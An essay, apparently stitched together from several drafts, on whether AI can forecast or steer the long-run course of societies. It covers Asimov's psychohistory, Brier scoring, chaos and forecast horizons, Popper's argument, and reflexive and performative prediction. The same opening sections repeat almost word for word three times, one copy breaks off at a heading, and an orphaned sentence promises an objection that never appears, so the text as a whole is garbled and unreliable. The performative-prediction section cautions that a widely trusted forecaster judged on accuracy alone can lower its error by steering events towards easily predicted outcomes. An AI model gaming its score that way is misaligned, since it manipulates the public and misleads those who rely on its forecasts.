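# Can AI forecast or steer the long-run course of societies?

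## What forecasting and steering a society would require

A society's trajectory is the path it takes over time through measurable conditions such as population, wealth, inequality and form of government. Forecasting a trajectory means stating in advance where it will lead, and steering a society means acting on it to bring about a chosen long-run outcome. Rulers, planners and revolutionaries have long tried both but have seldom recorded how well they did. Philosophers and social scientists have long disputed how far anyone can succeed at either over years, decades or centuries. Advanced AI has reopened the dispute because it can process more data and produce more forecasts than any ministry could.

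The most familiar picture of complete success is psychohistory, the fictional science in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* stories. In the stories, which the magazine *Astounding* ran between 1942 and 1950, a mathematician named Hari Seldon uses it to foresee the collapse of a galactic empire and plan the history that follows. Looper's *What Is Psychohistory In Apple TV+'s Foundation?* quotes Asimov's definition of psychohistory as a branch of mathematics that deals with "the reactions of human conglomerates to fixed social and economic stimuli". This definition assumes that the population is large enough for statistics to apply to it, and that the stimuli stay fixed, so that the rules connecting causes to reactions don't change. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Psychohistory* quotes a third assumption, that the population must know nothing of the analysis, "in order that its reactions be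 truly random".

Asimov was strongly sceptical that such a science could work. In the original stories, a mutant called the Mule, who can control other people's emotions, wrecks Seldon's plan. In the later sequels, mind-controlling robots turn out to have been secretly overseeing history. So even in the novels, the forecast comes true only because somebody is steering. The assumptions are still a useful guide, because real societies may fail to meet any of them.

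### Kinds of forecast, and how to score them

A plain forecast, such as "The Empire will fall," is an unconditional claim about an event, preferably stated as a probability. A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event given that another happens. A causal forecast predicts what an action would change, compared with not taking it.

People often confuse conditional and causal forecasts, and the confusion can reverse the advice they give. Suppose riots break out in 40% of the weeks in which a government has imposed a curfew and in 5% of the weeks in which it has not. Both figures are valid conditional forecasts, and someone who hears of a curfew should expect trouble. But governments impose curfews when trouble is already near, and without the curfew, riots might have broken out in 60% of those same weeks. The causal forecast would then be that a curfew lowers the risk by twenty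 percentage points, even though riots are more common in weeks with curfews. Anyone who wants to steer a society needs the causal forecast, which is the hardest of the three to check because nobody can observe what would have happened if the government had acted differently.

Checking a plain forecast is much easier. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it did not) over many questions. Lower scores are better. A score means little on its own, and the simplest comparison is with the score from always forecasting the base rate, which is how often events of that kind happen.

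Suppose a civil war will begin next year in one of ten countries, and one in ten is also the historical base rate. A forecaster who knows only the base rate gives every country a probability of 0.1. Nine of these forecasts miss by 0.1 and one misses by 0.9, so the average squared error, where lower is better, is (9 × 0.01 + 0.81) / 10 = 0.09. A better-informed forecaster who gives 0.6 to the country where war begins, 0.3 to one of the others and 0.1 to the remaining eight scores (0.16 + 0.09 + 0.08) / 10 = 0.033. A pundit who is 90% sure of war in the wrong country and rules it out everywhere else scores (0.81 + 1) / 10 = 0.181, about twice as bad as the forecaster who knew only the base rate.

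The score also rewards honesty. If the true probability of an event is p and the forecaster states q, the expected score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The first term is zero when the forecaster states the true probability. The second comes from chance, and no amount of skill can reduce it. This holds only if stating q does not change p.

With a score and a simple baseline such as the base rate, we can measure the forecast horizon, which is how far ahead a forecast still beats the baseline.

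### Why better measurement buys so little time

A forecaster who knows the rules of planetary motion exactly and the planets' present state almost exactly can predict their motion for centuries. In some other systems, the same knowledge does not allow forecasts that far ahead, because small errors grow at a rate proportional to their size. Mathematicians call these systems chaotic, or sensitive to initial conditions.

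The horizon follows in two lines. Let the initial error be e₀ and let errors grow at the rate λ, so that after a time t the error is e₀ multiplied by exp(λt). The forecast stops being useful when the error reaches the largest size its user can tolerate. Setting the two equal and taking logarithms gives

t = (1/λ) ln(tolerated error / initial error).

The initial error sits inside a logarithm, and that is the whole difficulty. Imagine a system whose errors double every day, measured to one part in a thousand, with a user who can tolerate an error of one part in ten. The ratio is 100, and the horizon is 6.6 days. Now let someone invent instruments a million times more precise. Since a million is very nearly twenty doublings, the horizon moves to about 26.6 days. A millionfold improvement has bought twenty days, and a second one would buy twenty more. (The formula holds only while errors are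 still small, and it takes for granted that the rules are known, so it flatters the forecaster.)

*Predictability of Complex Systems* (Xu, Bi and colleagues, 2025) similarly defines a "predictable time horizon" as the average time for which accuracy stays above a set threshold. The paper argues that if farmers need forecasts that are right 80% of the time, and the horizon at that standard is ten days, then money spent on monthly forecasts for them is wasted, whatever the method. But better methods are worth paying for where present accuracy falls well short of the limit of predictability.

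How much further ahead better measurement would let us forecast depends on λ, the rate at which errors grow. If errors about a society doubled only once a year, a millionfold improvement in measurement would extend the forecast by twenty years, which would be well worth having. Peter Turchin's *Psychohistory and Cliodynamics* argues that societies are complex and nonlinear enough that they "must behave chaotically", and that precise predictions decades or centuries ahead are therefore science fiction. Turchin, who coined the name cliodynamics for the mathematical study of historical change, is not opposed to prediction, so the concession carries some weight. But the essay infers chaos from complexity and gives no estimate of λ. Complexity alone does not show that a system is unpredictable. *Toward Cliodynamics* (Turchin, 2011) gives the counterexample of the larch budmoth, an insect of the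 Swiss Alps. A forest contains far more species than a society does, yet the budmoth population peaks every 8.5 years, at up to 100,000 times its lowest density.

### Weather, climate and crowds

Weather is the fairest physical comparison for forecasting societies, because scientists know the laws of fluid motion very well and governments pay for the measurements. Even so, Turchin put the limit of weather forecasting in 2011 at seven to ten days.

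AI has since improved the forecasts within that limit. Fortune (2025) reported that in August 2025 Google DeepMind's hurricane model beat the US National Hurricane Center's official forecast for the first 72 hours of Hurricane Erin, as well as a number of physics-based models. The center began to use the model in its official forecasts that year. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that when Hurricane Isaias formed in October 2026, conventional models at first had it heading towards southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's predicted the western Florida Panhandle from the outset. The storm came ashore near Destin, in the Panhandle. Single storms are weak evidence, but average results also show an improvement. Google DeepMind (2026) found that its three-day cyclone forecasts were as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, an advance that normally takes about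 a decade.

A decade of progress therefore added one day of lead time. That day matters a great deal for an evacuation, but it is a modest gain in terms of the formula. If errors in a storm's track doubled every two days, a model would gain a day of lead time by making its errors about 29% smaller. Forecasters got closer to a fixed limit on how far ahead they can predict, and no one now forecasts a hurricane's landfall months ahead.

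Yet anyone can forecast six months ahead that July in Paris will be warmer than January. Two simulations of the atmosphere that start from almost identical conditions will soon produce storms on different days, but nearly the same average temperature for the month. This happens because a chaotic system stays within a limited set of states, called an attractor, and visits different parts of that set with steady frequencies. An error in the starting point changes the order of the visits but not their frequencies. Climate consists of these frequencies, which depend on sunlight, oceans and the composition of the air. A climate forecast for the next century is therefore conditional, stating how much warming to expect for a given amount of carbon dioxide.

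Turchin's hope for history rests on the same distinction. Individual choices constantly knock a society off its course ("we are all 'Mules'"), but if a peak of some kind is coming, those choices can only change its timing or make it somewhat higher or lower. Turchin tested this hope publicly in 2010 by forecasting unrest in the United States.

Whether societies have a climate in this sense is an open question, and there are two reasons for doubt that don't depend on chaos. The first concerns Asimov's large population. Averages settle down when the things averaged are independent, like the molecules of a gas, but people copy one another, as in fashions and panics. If the choices of any two people have a correlation of only 0.01, an average over eight billion people is about as precise as an average over a hundred independent people.

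The other is path dependence, the lasting influence of early and often accidental events on later outcomes. Suppose an urn holds one red and one blue ball, and someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and returns it with another of the same colour. The share of red balls soon stops changing much, and an observer who arrived late might think the urn always produces that share. But each new run of the experiment settles at a different share, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely, and the first few draws largely determine which. A technical standard or a state religion may develop in a similar way, very stable once established but almost impossible to forecast beforehand. Historians have only one run to study, and averaging over time within it will not show how other runs would have turned out.

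### Popper's argument from the growth of knowledge

Asimov's "fixed" stimuli raise a separate problem. Climate forecasts work because the laws of physics do not change over the period being forecast. The philosopher Karl Popper argued that history depends just as much on what people know, which does change.

In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Popper argues that the growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history, and that nobody can predict the course of history because nobody can predict by scientific methods how knowledge will grow. He was arguing against "historicism", the belief that history moves by laws towards a fixed end, and especially against Marxism. His argument depends mainly on the claim that the growth of knowledge can't be predicted. He thought it almost obvious that we "cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow", because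 anyone who could describe a future discovery in full would already have made it. He also claimed to have a stricter proof, which he published later, that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results.

David Gordon-style objections to arguments of this shape are easy to state, and Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* states one bluntly.

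## What forecasting and steering a society would require

A society's trajectory is how its measurable conditions, such as population, wealth, inequality and form of government, change over time. Forecasting a trajectory means stating in advance where it will lead. Steering a society means acting on it to bring about a chosen long-run outcome. Rulers, planners and revolutionaries have long tried to do both, but have seldom recorded how often they succeeded. Philosophers and social scientists have long disagreed about how far anyone can succeed at either over years, decades or centuries. Advanced AI has reopened the dispute because it can process more data and produce more forecasts than any ministry could.

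The most familiar picture of complete success is fictional. Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* stories, which the magazine *Astounding* ran between 1942 and 1950, follow the plan of Hari Seldon, a mathematician who foresees the collapse of a galactic empire and maps out the history that will follow. Looper's *What Is Psychohistory In Apple TV+'s Foundation?* quotes Asimov's definition of Seldon's science, "psychohistory", as a branch of mathematics that deals with "the reactions of human conglomerates to fixed social and economic stimuli". This definition assumes that the population is large enough for statistics to apply to it, and that the stimuli stay fixed, so that the rules connecting causes to reactions do not change. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Psychohistory* quotes a third assumption, that the population must know nothing of the analysis, "in order that its reactions be truly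 random".

Asimov was strongly sceptical that such a science could work. In the original stories, a mutant called the Mule, who can control people's emotions, disrupts Seldon's plan. In later sequels, mind-controlling robots turn out to have been secretly overseeing history. So even in the novels, the forecast holds only because someone is steering events. The assumptions are still a useful guide to forecasting and steering real societies, because those societies may fail to meet any one of them.

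### Kinds of forecast, and how to score them

A plain forecast, such as "The Empire will fall," makes a claim about an event, or preferably gives its probability, without conditions. A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event given that another happens. A causal forecast compares what would happen if an action were taken with what would happen if it were not.

People easily confuse conditional and causal forecasts, and the confusion can reverse the advice. Suppose that riots break out in 40% of the weeks in which a government has imposed a curfew and in 5% of the weeks in which it has not. Both figures are good conditional forecasts, and someone who hears of a curfew should expect trouble. But governments impose curfews when trouble is already near, and without the curfew, riots might have broken out in 60% of those same weeks. The causal forecast would then be that a curfew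 lowers the risk by 20 percentage points, even though riots are more common in weeks with curfews. Steering a society requires causal forecasts, which are the hardest kind to check because nobody can observe what would have happened in the same weeks without a curfew.

Checking a plain forecast is much easier. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it did not), averaged over many questions. Lower scores are better. A score means little without a comparison, and the simplest is the score from always forecasting the base rate, which is how often events of that kind happen.

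If a civil war will begin next year in one of ten countries, and the historical base rate is also one in ten, a forecaster who knows only the base rate gives every country a probability of 0.1. Nine of these forecasts miss by 0.1 and one misses by 0.9, so the score, which is the mean squared error, is (9 × 0.01 + 0.81) / 10 = 0.09. A better-informed forecaster who gives 0.6 to the country where war begins, 0.3 to one of the others, and 0.1 to the remaining eight scores (0.16 + 0.09 + 0.08) / 10 = 0.033. A pundit who is 90% sure of war in the wrong country and rules it out everywhere else scores (0.81 + 1) / 10 = 0.181, about twice as bad as the forecaster who knew only the base rate.

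The score also rewards honesty. If the true probability of an event is p and the forecaster states q, the expected score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The first term is zero when the forecaster states the true probability. The second term comes from chance, so skill can't remove it. This holds only if stating q doesn't change p.

The forecast horizon is how far ahead forecasts still score better than a simple baseline, such as the base rate.

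### Why better measurement buys so little time

Knowing a system's rules exactly and its present state almost exactly is enough to forecast the motion of the planets for centuries, but it is not enough for some other systems, because small errors in them grow exponentially. Mathematicians call such systems chaotic and describe them as sensitive to initial conditions.

The horizon follows in two lines. Let the initial error be e₀ and let errors grow at the rate λ, so that after a time t the error is e₀ multiplied by exp(λt). The forecast stops being useful when the error reaches the largest size its user can tolerate. Setting the two equal and taking logarithms gives

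t = (1/λ) ln(tolerated error / initial error).

The initial error sits inside a logarithm, and that is the whole difficulty. Imagine a system whose errors double every day, with instruments accurate to one part in a thousand and a user who can tolerate an error of one part in ten. The ratio is 100, and the horizon is 6.6 days. Now let someone invent instruments a million times more precise. Since a million is very nearly twenty doublings, the horizon moves to about 26.6 days. A millionfold improvement has bought twenty days, and a second one would buy twenty more. (The formula holds only while errors are still small, and it takes for granted that the forecaster knows the rules, so it is generous.)

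Xu, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictability of Complex Systems*, similarly define a "predictable time horizon" as the average time for which accuracy stays above a set threshold. They argue that if farmers need forecasts that are right 80% of the time, and the horizon at that standard is ten days, research on monthly forecasts will not help them. Better methods are worth developing where current accuracy is well below the limit.

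How far ahead a society can be forecast depends on λ, the rate at which errors grow. If errors doubled only once a year, a millionfold improvement in measurement would extend the forecast by about twenty years, a worthwhile gain. In *Psychohistory and Cliodynamics*, Peter Turchin argues that societies are complex and nonlinear enough that they "must behave chaotically", and that precise predictions decades or centuries ahead are therefore science fiction. Turchin proposed the name cliodynamics for a mathematical science of history and is not opposed to prediction, so his concession carries some weight. But he infers chaos from complexity, and the essay gives no estimate of λ. Complex systems can also behave regularly. Turchin (2011) notes in *Toward Cliodynamics* that a forest contains a huge number of interacting species, yet the larch budmoth, an insect of the Swiss Alps, reaches a population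 peak every 8.5 years, at densities 100,000 times those of the trough.

### Weather, climate and crowds

Weather is the fairest physical comparison, because scientists know the laws of fluid motion very well and governments pay for the measurements. Even so, Turchin wrote in 2011 that weather could be forecast no more than seven to ten days ahead.

AI has since improved forecasts within that limit. Fortune (2025) reported that in August 2025 Google DeepMind's hurricane model beat the US National Hurricane Center's official forecast for the first 72 hours of Hurricane Erin, as well as several physics-based models. The center began using the model in its official forecasts that year. When Hurricane Isaias formed in October 2026, conventional models at first predicted that it would head towards southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's predicted the western Florida Panhandle from the start, according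 to *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026). The storm came ashore near Destin, in the Panhandle. Single storms are weak evidence, but DeepMind's model also did better on average. Google DeepMind (2026) found that its three-day cyclone forecasts were as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, an improvement equal to about a decade of progress in meteorology.

A decade of progress has added one day of lead time, which matters a great deal for an evacuation but is modest in terms of the formula. If errors in a storm's track doubled every two days, a model would gain that day by making its errors about 29% smaller. No one forecasts a hurricane's landfall months ahead.

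Yet anyone can forecast, months ahead, that July in Paris will be warmer than January. Two simulations of the atmosphere that start from almost identical conditions will soon differ on which days have storms, but they will give nearly the same average temperature over many Julys. This is because a chaotic system stays within a limited set of states, called an attractor, and visits different parts of that set with steady frequencies. An error in the starting point changes the order of the visits but not their frequencies. Those frequencies make up the climate and depend on sunlight, oceans and the composition of the air, so a forecast of warming over the next century is conditional on the amount of carbon dioxide in the air.

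Turchin's hope for history rests on the same distinction. Individual choices constantly disturb a society's course, but if a peak of some kind is on the way, they can only delay or hasten it, or make it somewhat higher or lower. In 2010, Turchin tested this hope publicly by forecasting unrest in the United States.

Whether societies have a climate in this sense is an open question, and some reasons for doubt have nothing to do with chaos. One concerns Asimov's large population. Individual differences average out in a large group when its members behave independently, as the molecules of a gas very nearly do, but people copy one another, as in fashions and panics. If the choices of any two people have a correlation of only 0.01, an average over eight billion people is about as precise as an average over a hundred independent people.

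Another is path dependence, the lasting influence of early and often accidental events on later outcomes. Suppose an urn holds one red and one blue ball, and someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and returns it with another of the same colour. The share of red balls gradually settles, and an observer who arrived late might think the urn always produces that share. But if the experiment were rerun, the share would settle at a different value, determined largely by the early draws, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. A technical standard or a state religion may have a similar history, very stable once established but almost impossible to forecast beforehand. Historians have only one run, and watching it for longer will not show them where others would have settled.

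### Popper's argument from the growth of knowledge

Asimov's "fixed" stimuli raise a separate problem. Climate forecasts work because the laws of physics do not change over the period being forecast. The philosopher Karl Popper argued that history depends just as much on what people know, which does change.

In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Popper argued that nobody can predict the course of history, because the growth of human knowledge strongly influences it and nobody can predict that growth by scientific methods. He was arguing against "historicism", the belief that history moves by laws towards a determinate end, with Marxism as the leading case. His argument depends mainly on the claim that the growth of knowledge is unpredictable. He found it convincing in itself that we "cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow", because anyone who could describe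 a future discovery in full would already have made it. He also claimed to have a stricter proof, which he published later, that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results.

Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* argues that the shorter version of Popper's argument is fallacious. If "future knowledge" means by definition what nobody knows yet, then nobody has it now, but it does not follow that there will be any. Similarly, students do not know the answers to questions they cannot answer, but an exam may contain no such questions. This objection seems logically right, but it does little to help the historicist, since the same essay grants that the past is full of discoveries no one anticipated and that the future probably will be too. Popper offered his argument as a strict proof, but it is better taken as a very well supported generalisation. Unpredictability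 is also a matter of degree, since some people at the beginning of the twentieth century predicted television without any idea of how to build a set.

Popper's argument against predicting history is narrower than its fame suggests. In a passage quoted by the blogger naimisha_forest in *Can we predict the future course of history?*, he applies it to historical developments only so far as they may be "influenced by the growth of our knowledge", and he accepts that economists can predict what will happen under stated conditions. Many forecasts therefore fall outside the argument. For example, everyone who will be forty in 2060 is already alive, so a forecast of their number depends mostly on death rates and hardly at all on inventions. The argument does apply to the price of energy in 2060, which could depend heavily on inventions.

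Another of Popper's arguments, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, is that astronomers' success in predicting eclipses does not show that a science of society could predict revolutions. Natural science, he argued, mostly yields predictions of the form "if X happens, Y will happen". He called these conditional, but in the terms used above a law of this kind supports causal forecasts, because it holds whether X comes about by accident or by somebody's decision. To predict the date of an eclipse, astronomers combine such laws with the present positions of the sun, earth and moon. They can do this over long periods only because the solar system is isolated, stationary and repetitive, and a society is none of those things. Popper held that historicists mistake trends for laws of history, and that a trend can reverse as soon as the conditions behind it change.

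Turchin replies that scientists predict mainly to test theories, and that the data for such a test need not lie in the future. Suppose one theory implies that some quantity was rising in a past society, another implies that it was falling, and nobody yet knows which is right. Historians can find out from the archives. This is an out-of-sample test, which checks a theory against data its makers did not use to build it. Enough such tests would make history a science in the ordinary sense, but they would not enable it to forecast the next century, and Turchin does not claim that they would.

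Popper's remark about machines applies to AI. A fast computer can predict the output of a slower one by running the same calculation first, so an AI system might foresee discoveries that human scientists would otherwise have made decades later. But those discoveries would then be present knowledge, and the society that has them would include the AI system and could not predict that system's next results. If AI speeds up the growth of knowledge, more of the future will depend on discoveries that Popper argued cannot be predicted, and forecasts that hold technology constant will go out of date sooner.

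### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Asimov kept the public ignorant of the forecasts to avoid reflexivity, which occurs when people react to a forecast and change the events it describes. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that reflexivity made economic forecasting impossible, because any forecast published with enough authority would change what people did, making the forecast wrong (recounted in Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023, *Performative Prediction*). A traffic service that predicts an empty road, for example, will help to fill it. But reactions can also help a forecast come true. If a video site predicts that a viewer will like a film and so displays it prominently, the viewer is more likely to watch it.

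Turchin thinks Asimov's worry is overdone because most people don't care what a scientist predicts. That is a reasonable argument about an obscure professor, but it would not apply to an AI system whose forecasts a finance ministry acted on daily.

Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in a separate paper the same year, showed that reflexivity does not in principle rule out accurate public forecasts. Grunberg and Modigliani studied prices and distinguished private forecasts, which cannot affect events, from public ones, which can. Simon studied election polls. If a forecaster announces that an event has probability q, people's reactions may change its probability to R(q). The forecast is consistent if R(q) = q. Because probabilities lie between 0 and 1, a graph of R(q) against q starts on or above the diagonal where the two are equal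 and ends on or below it. If R is continuous, the curve must meet the diagonal somewhere, so there is at least one forecast that is still correct after everyone has heard it and reacted.

Suppose an institute announces a probability q of riots in a city, and the city prepares more when the figure is higher, so that the true probability becomes 0.6 − 0.5q. If the institute announces 0, nobody prepares and the risk is 0.6. If it announces 0.6, the preparations reduce the risk to 0.3, so the forecast is twice the true risk. An announcement of 0.4 would be accurate, because q = 0.4 solves the equation q = 0.6 − 0.5q.

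A consistent forecast may not exist if the response to it jumps. Suppose the city calls in extra police only when the announced risk exceeds 0.5, and the risk is 0.2 with them and 0.7 without them. Any announcement up to 0.5 then leads to a risk of 0.7, and any higher one leads to a risk of 0.2, so no announcement can match the resulting risk. Official thresholds like this are common. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in otherwise well-behaved model economies, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it uses a very narrow class of data.

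Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, also objects that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster must know the whole function R, including how far people will believe the announcement, and might never find the correct forecast even where one exists. His own model doesn't assume the forecaster has that knowledge. It divides people into "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a jam, and "trackers", who do the same as they expect others to do, like depositors in a bank run. Among hermits, forecasting in public is about as hard as forecasting in private. Among trackers who fully believe the forecaster, a correct public forecast is possible even where a correct private one is not. If such depositors are told either that their bank is sound or that there will be a run, they will make the announcement true, so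 it is hard to say in what sense the forecaster is still forecasting.

Machine-learning researchers encountered the same problem when their models began to change the data they were built to predict. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), an earlier paper with the same main title as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey, gives the example of a bank that charges an applicant a high interest rate because it thinks default is likely, which makes default more likely. The usual remedy is to retrain the model repeatedly on the new data. In the riot example, that would mean announcing the risk that followed the previous announcement: 0.6, then 0.3, 0.45, 0.375, 0.4125, approaching 0.4. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges in this way if the loss function is suitably curved and the population does not react too strongly. For the riot forecast, the risk must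 change by less than the announcement does. If the reaction is steeper, say 0.8 − 1.2q with a floor at zero, a consistent forecast still exists at about 0.36, but retraining from any other starting point produces wider and wider swings until the forecast alternates between 0 and 0.8.

A forecast that retraining would leave unchanged is "performatively stable" in their terms, but it may not have the best score. With the original reaction, announcing 0.4 gives an expected Brier score of 0.24. Announcing 0.425 makes the true risk 0.3875, so the forecast is wrong by nearly four percentage points, but the expected score improves slightly, to 0.239, because events further from even odds are easier to predict. The gain is trivial here but grows with the forecaster's influence. If people trusted the institute so much that any probability it announced came true, it could get a perfect score by announcing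 either that riots were certain or that they were impossible. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe the general case, in which a predictor can reduce its errors by learning how the world is or by steering the world towards a state that is easier to predict. An accuracy score does not distinguish the two, which is a reason for caution about training a widely trusted AI forecaster on accuracy alone.

People sometimes make predictions to change the outcome. *When Predictions Shape Reality*, a 2026 review of this research, mentions the doctor who predicts a disease to prevent it.

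## What forecasting and steering a society would require

A society's trajectory is how its measurable conditions, such as population, wealth, inequality and form of government, change over time. Forecasting a trajectory means stating in advance where it will lead. Steering a society means acting on it to bring about a chosen long-run outcome. Rulers, planners and revolutionaries have long tried both, but have seldom tracked how well they did. Philosophers and social scientists have long disagreed about how far anyone can succeed at either over years, decades or centuries. Advanced AI has reopened the dispute because machines can now take in more data and produce more forecasts than any ministry could.

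The most familiar example of complete success in forecasting and steering a society is fictional. In Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* stories, which the magazine *Astounding* ran between 1942 and 1950, a mathematician named Hari Seldon foresees the collapse of a galactic empire and plans the history that will follow. Seldon's science is "psychohistory". Looper's *What Is Psychohistory In Apple TV+'s Foundation?* quotes Asimov's definition, a branch of mathematics that deals with "the reactions of human conglomerates to fixed social and economic stimuli". This definition assumes that the population is large enough for statistics to apply to it, and that the stimuli stay fixed, so that the rules connecting causes to reactions do not change. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Psychohistory* quotes a further assumption, that the population must know nothing of the analysis, "in order that its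 reactions be truly random".

Asimov was strongly sceptical that such a science could work. In the original stories, Seldon's plan is disrupted by the Mule, a mutant who can control other people's emotions. In later sequels, a hidden conspiracy of mind-controlling robots turns out to have been overseeing history. So even in the novels, the forecast stays accurate only because somebody is steering events. The assumptions are still useful for thinking about real societies, because a real society may fail to meet any one of them.

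### Kinds of forecast, and how to score them

A plain forecast, such as "The Empire will fall," makes a claim about an event, or preferably gives its probability, with no conditions attached. A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event given that another happens. A causal forecast predicts what would change if an action were taken rather than not taken.

People easily confuse conditional and causal forecasts, and the confusion can reverse the advice they give. Suppose that riots break out in 40% of the weeks in which a government has imposed a curfew and in 5% of the weeks in which it has not. Both figures are sound conditional forecasts, and someone who hears of a curfew should think a riot more likely. But governments impose curfews when riots already seem likely, and without the curfew, riots might have broken out in 60% of those same weeks. The causal forecast would then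 be that a curfew lowers the risk by 20 percentage points, even though riots are more common in weeks with a curfew. Steering a society requires causal forecasts, which are the hardest kind to check because nobody can observe what would have happened in the same weeks without a curfew.

Checking a plain forecast is much easier. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it did not), averaged over many questions. Lower scores are better. A score means little without a baseline, and the simplest baseline is the score a forecaster would get by always giving the base rate, which is how often events of that kind happen.

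Suppose a civil war will begin next year in one of ten countries, and the historical base rate is also one in ten. A forecaster who knows only the base rate gives each country a probability of 0.1. Nine forecasts miss by 0.1 and one misses by 0.9, so the score is (9 × 0.01 + 0.81) / 10 = 0.09. A better-informed forecaster who gives 0.6 to the country where war begins, 0.3 to one of the others, and 0.1 to the remaining eight scores (0.16 + 0.09 + 0.08) / 10 = 0.033. A pundit who is 90% sure of war in the wrong country and rules it out everywhere else scores (0.81 + 1) / 10 = 0.181, about twice as bad as the forecaster who knew only the base rate.

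The score also rewards honesty. If the true probability of an event is p and the forecaster states q, the expected score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The first term is zero when the forecaster states the true probability. The second comes from chance, and no skill can remove it. This holds only if stating q does not change p.

The forecast horizon is how far ahead a forecaster's predictions still score better than a simple baseline, such as the base rate.

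### Why better measurement buys so little time

A forecaster who knows the rules of planetary motion exactly and the planets' present state almost exactly can predict their motion for centuries. In some other systems, equally good knowledge is not enough to forecast that far, because small errors grow exponentially. Mathematicians call these systems chaotic and describe them as sensitive to initial conditions.

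The horizon follows in two lines. Let the initial error be e₀ and let errors grow at the rate λ, so that after a time t the error is e₀ multiplied by exp(λt). The forecast stops being useful when the error reaches the largest size its user can tolerate. Setting the two equal and taking logarithms gives

t = (1/λ) ln(tolerated error / initial error).

The initial error sits inside a logarithm, and that is the whole difficulty. Imagine a system whose errors double every day, with instruments accurate to one part in a thousand and a user who can tolerate an error of one part in ten. The ratio is 100, and the horizon is 6.6 days. Now let someone invent instruments a million times more precise. Since a million is very nearly twenty doublings, the horizon moves to about 26.6 days. A millionfold improvement has bought twenty days, and a second one would buy twenty more. (The formula holds only while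 errors are still small, and it takes for granted that the forecaster knows the rules, so it is generous.)

Xu, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictability of Complex Systems*, similarly define a "predictable time horizon" as the average time for which accuracy stays above a set threshold. They use it to judge which research would be useful. If farmers need forecasts that are right 80% of the time, and the horizon at that standard is ten days, research on monthly forecasts won't help them. But where current accuracy is well below its limit, better methods are worth funding.

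How much better measurement would help depends on λ, the rate at which errors grow. If errors about a society doubled only once a year, measuring it a million times more precisely would extend forecasts by twenty years, a worthwhile gain. Peter Turchin, in *Psychohistory and Cliodynamics*, argues that societies are complex and nonlinear enough that they "must behave chaotically", and that precise predictions decades or centuries ahead are therefore science fiction. Turchin proposed the name cliodynamics for a mathematical science of history and is not opposed to prediction, so his concession carries some weight. But in that essay he infers chaos from complexity without estimating λ, and complexity alone does not establish chaos. Turchin (2011) gives a counterexample in *Toward Cliodynamics*. A forest contains a huge number of interacting species, yet the population of the larch budmoth, an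 insect of the Swiss Alps, peaks every 8.5 years, at densities 100,000 times those of the trough.

### Weather, climate and crowds

Weather is the fairest physical comparison, because scientists know the laws of fluid motion very well and governments pay for the measurements. Even so, in 2011 Turchin put the limit of weather forecasting at seven to ten days.

AI has since improved the forecasts within that limit. In August 2025, Google DeepMind's hurricane model beat the US National Hurricane Center's official forecast and several physics-based models for the first 72 hours of Hurricane Erin (Fortune, 2025). The center began using the model in its official forecasts that year. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that when Hurricane Isaias formed in October 2026, conventional models at first predicted that it would head towards southeastern Louisiana, while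 DeepMind's model predicted the western Florida Panhandle from the start. The storm came ashore there, near Destin. Single storms are weak evidence, but Google DeepMind (2026) found that, on average, its three-day cyclone forecasts were as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, an advance equal to roughly a decade of meteorological progress.

A decade of progress therefore added one day of lead time. That day matters a great deal for an evacuation, but under the formula, gaining it takes only a modest reduction in error. If errors in a storm's track doubled every two days, a model would gain a day of lead time by making its errors about 29% smaller. No one forecasts a hurricane's landfall months ahead.

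Yet anyone can forecast, months ahead, that Paris will be warmer in July than in January. Two simulations of the atmosphere that start from almost identical conditions will soon differ on which days have storms, but their average temperatures over many Julys will be nearly the same. This is because a chaotic system stays within a limited set of states, which mathematicians call an attractor, and visits different parts of that set with steady frequencies. An error in the starting point changes the order of the visits but not the frequencies. Those frequencies make up the climate, and they depend on sunlight, oceans and the composition of the air. A climate forecast for the next century is therefore conditional, predicting how much warming would follow from a given amount of carbon dioxide.

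Turchin's hope for history rests on the same distinction. Individual choices constantly push a society off course, but if a peak of some kind is coming, they can only change its timing and, somewhat, its height. Turchin put this hope to a public test in 2010 by forecasting unrest in the United States.

Whether societies have a climate in this sense is an open question, and some reasons for doubt are unrelated to chaos. One concerns Asimov's large population. Averages settle down as a population grows if its members are nearly independent, as the molecules of a gas are, but people copy one another, as they do in fashions and panics. If the choices of any two people have a correlation of only 0.01, an average over eight billion people is about as precise as an average over a hundred independent people.

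Another is path dependence, the lasting influence of early and often accidental events on later outcomes. Suppose an urn holds one red and one blue ball, and someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and returns it with another of the same colour. The share of red balls gradually settles, and an observer who arrived late might mistake that share for a fixed property of the urn. But the early draws largely determine where it settles, and if the experiment is rerun, every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. A technical standard or a state religion may develop in a similar way, becoming very stable once established but being nearly impossible to forecast beforehand. Historians have only one run to study, and watching it for longer will not reveal where others would have settled.

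### Popper's argument from the growth of knowledge

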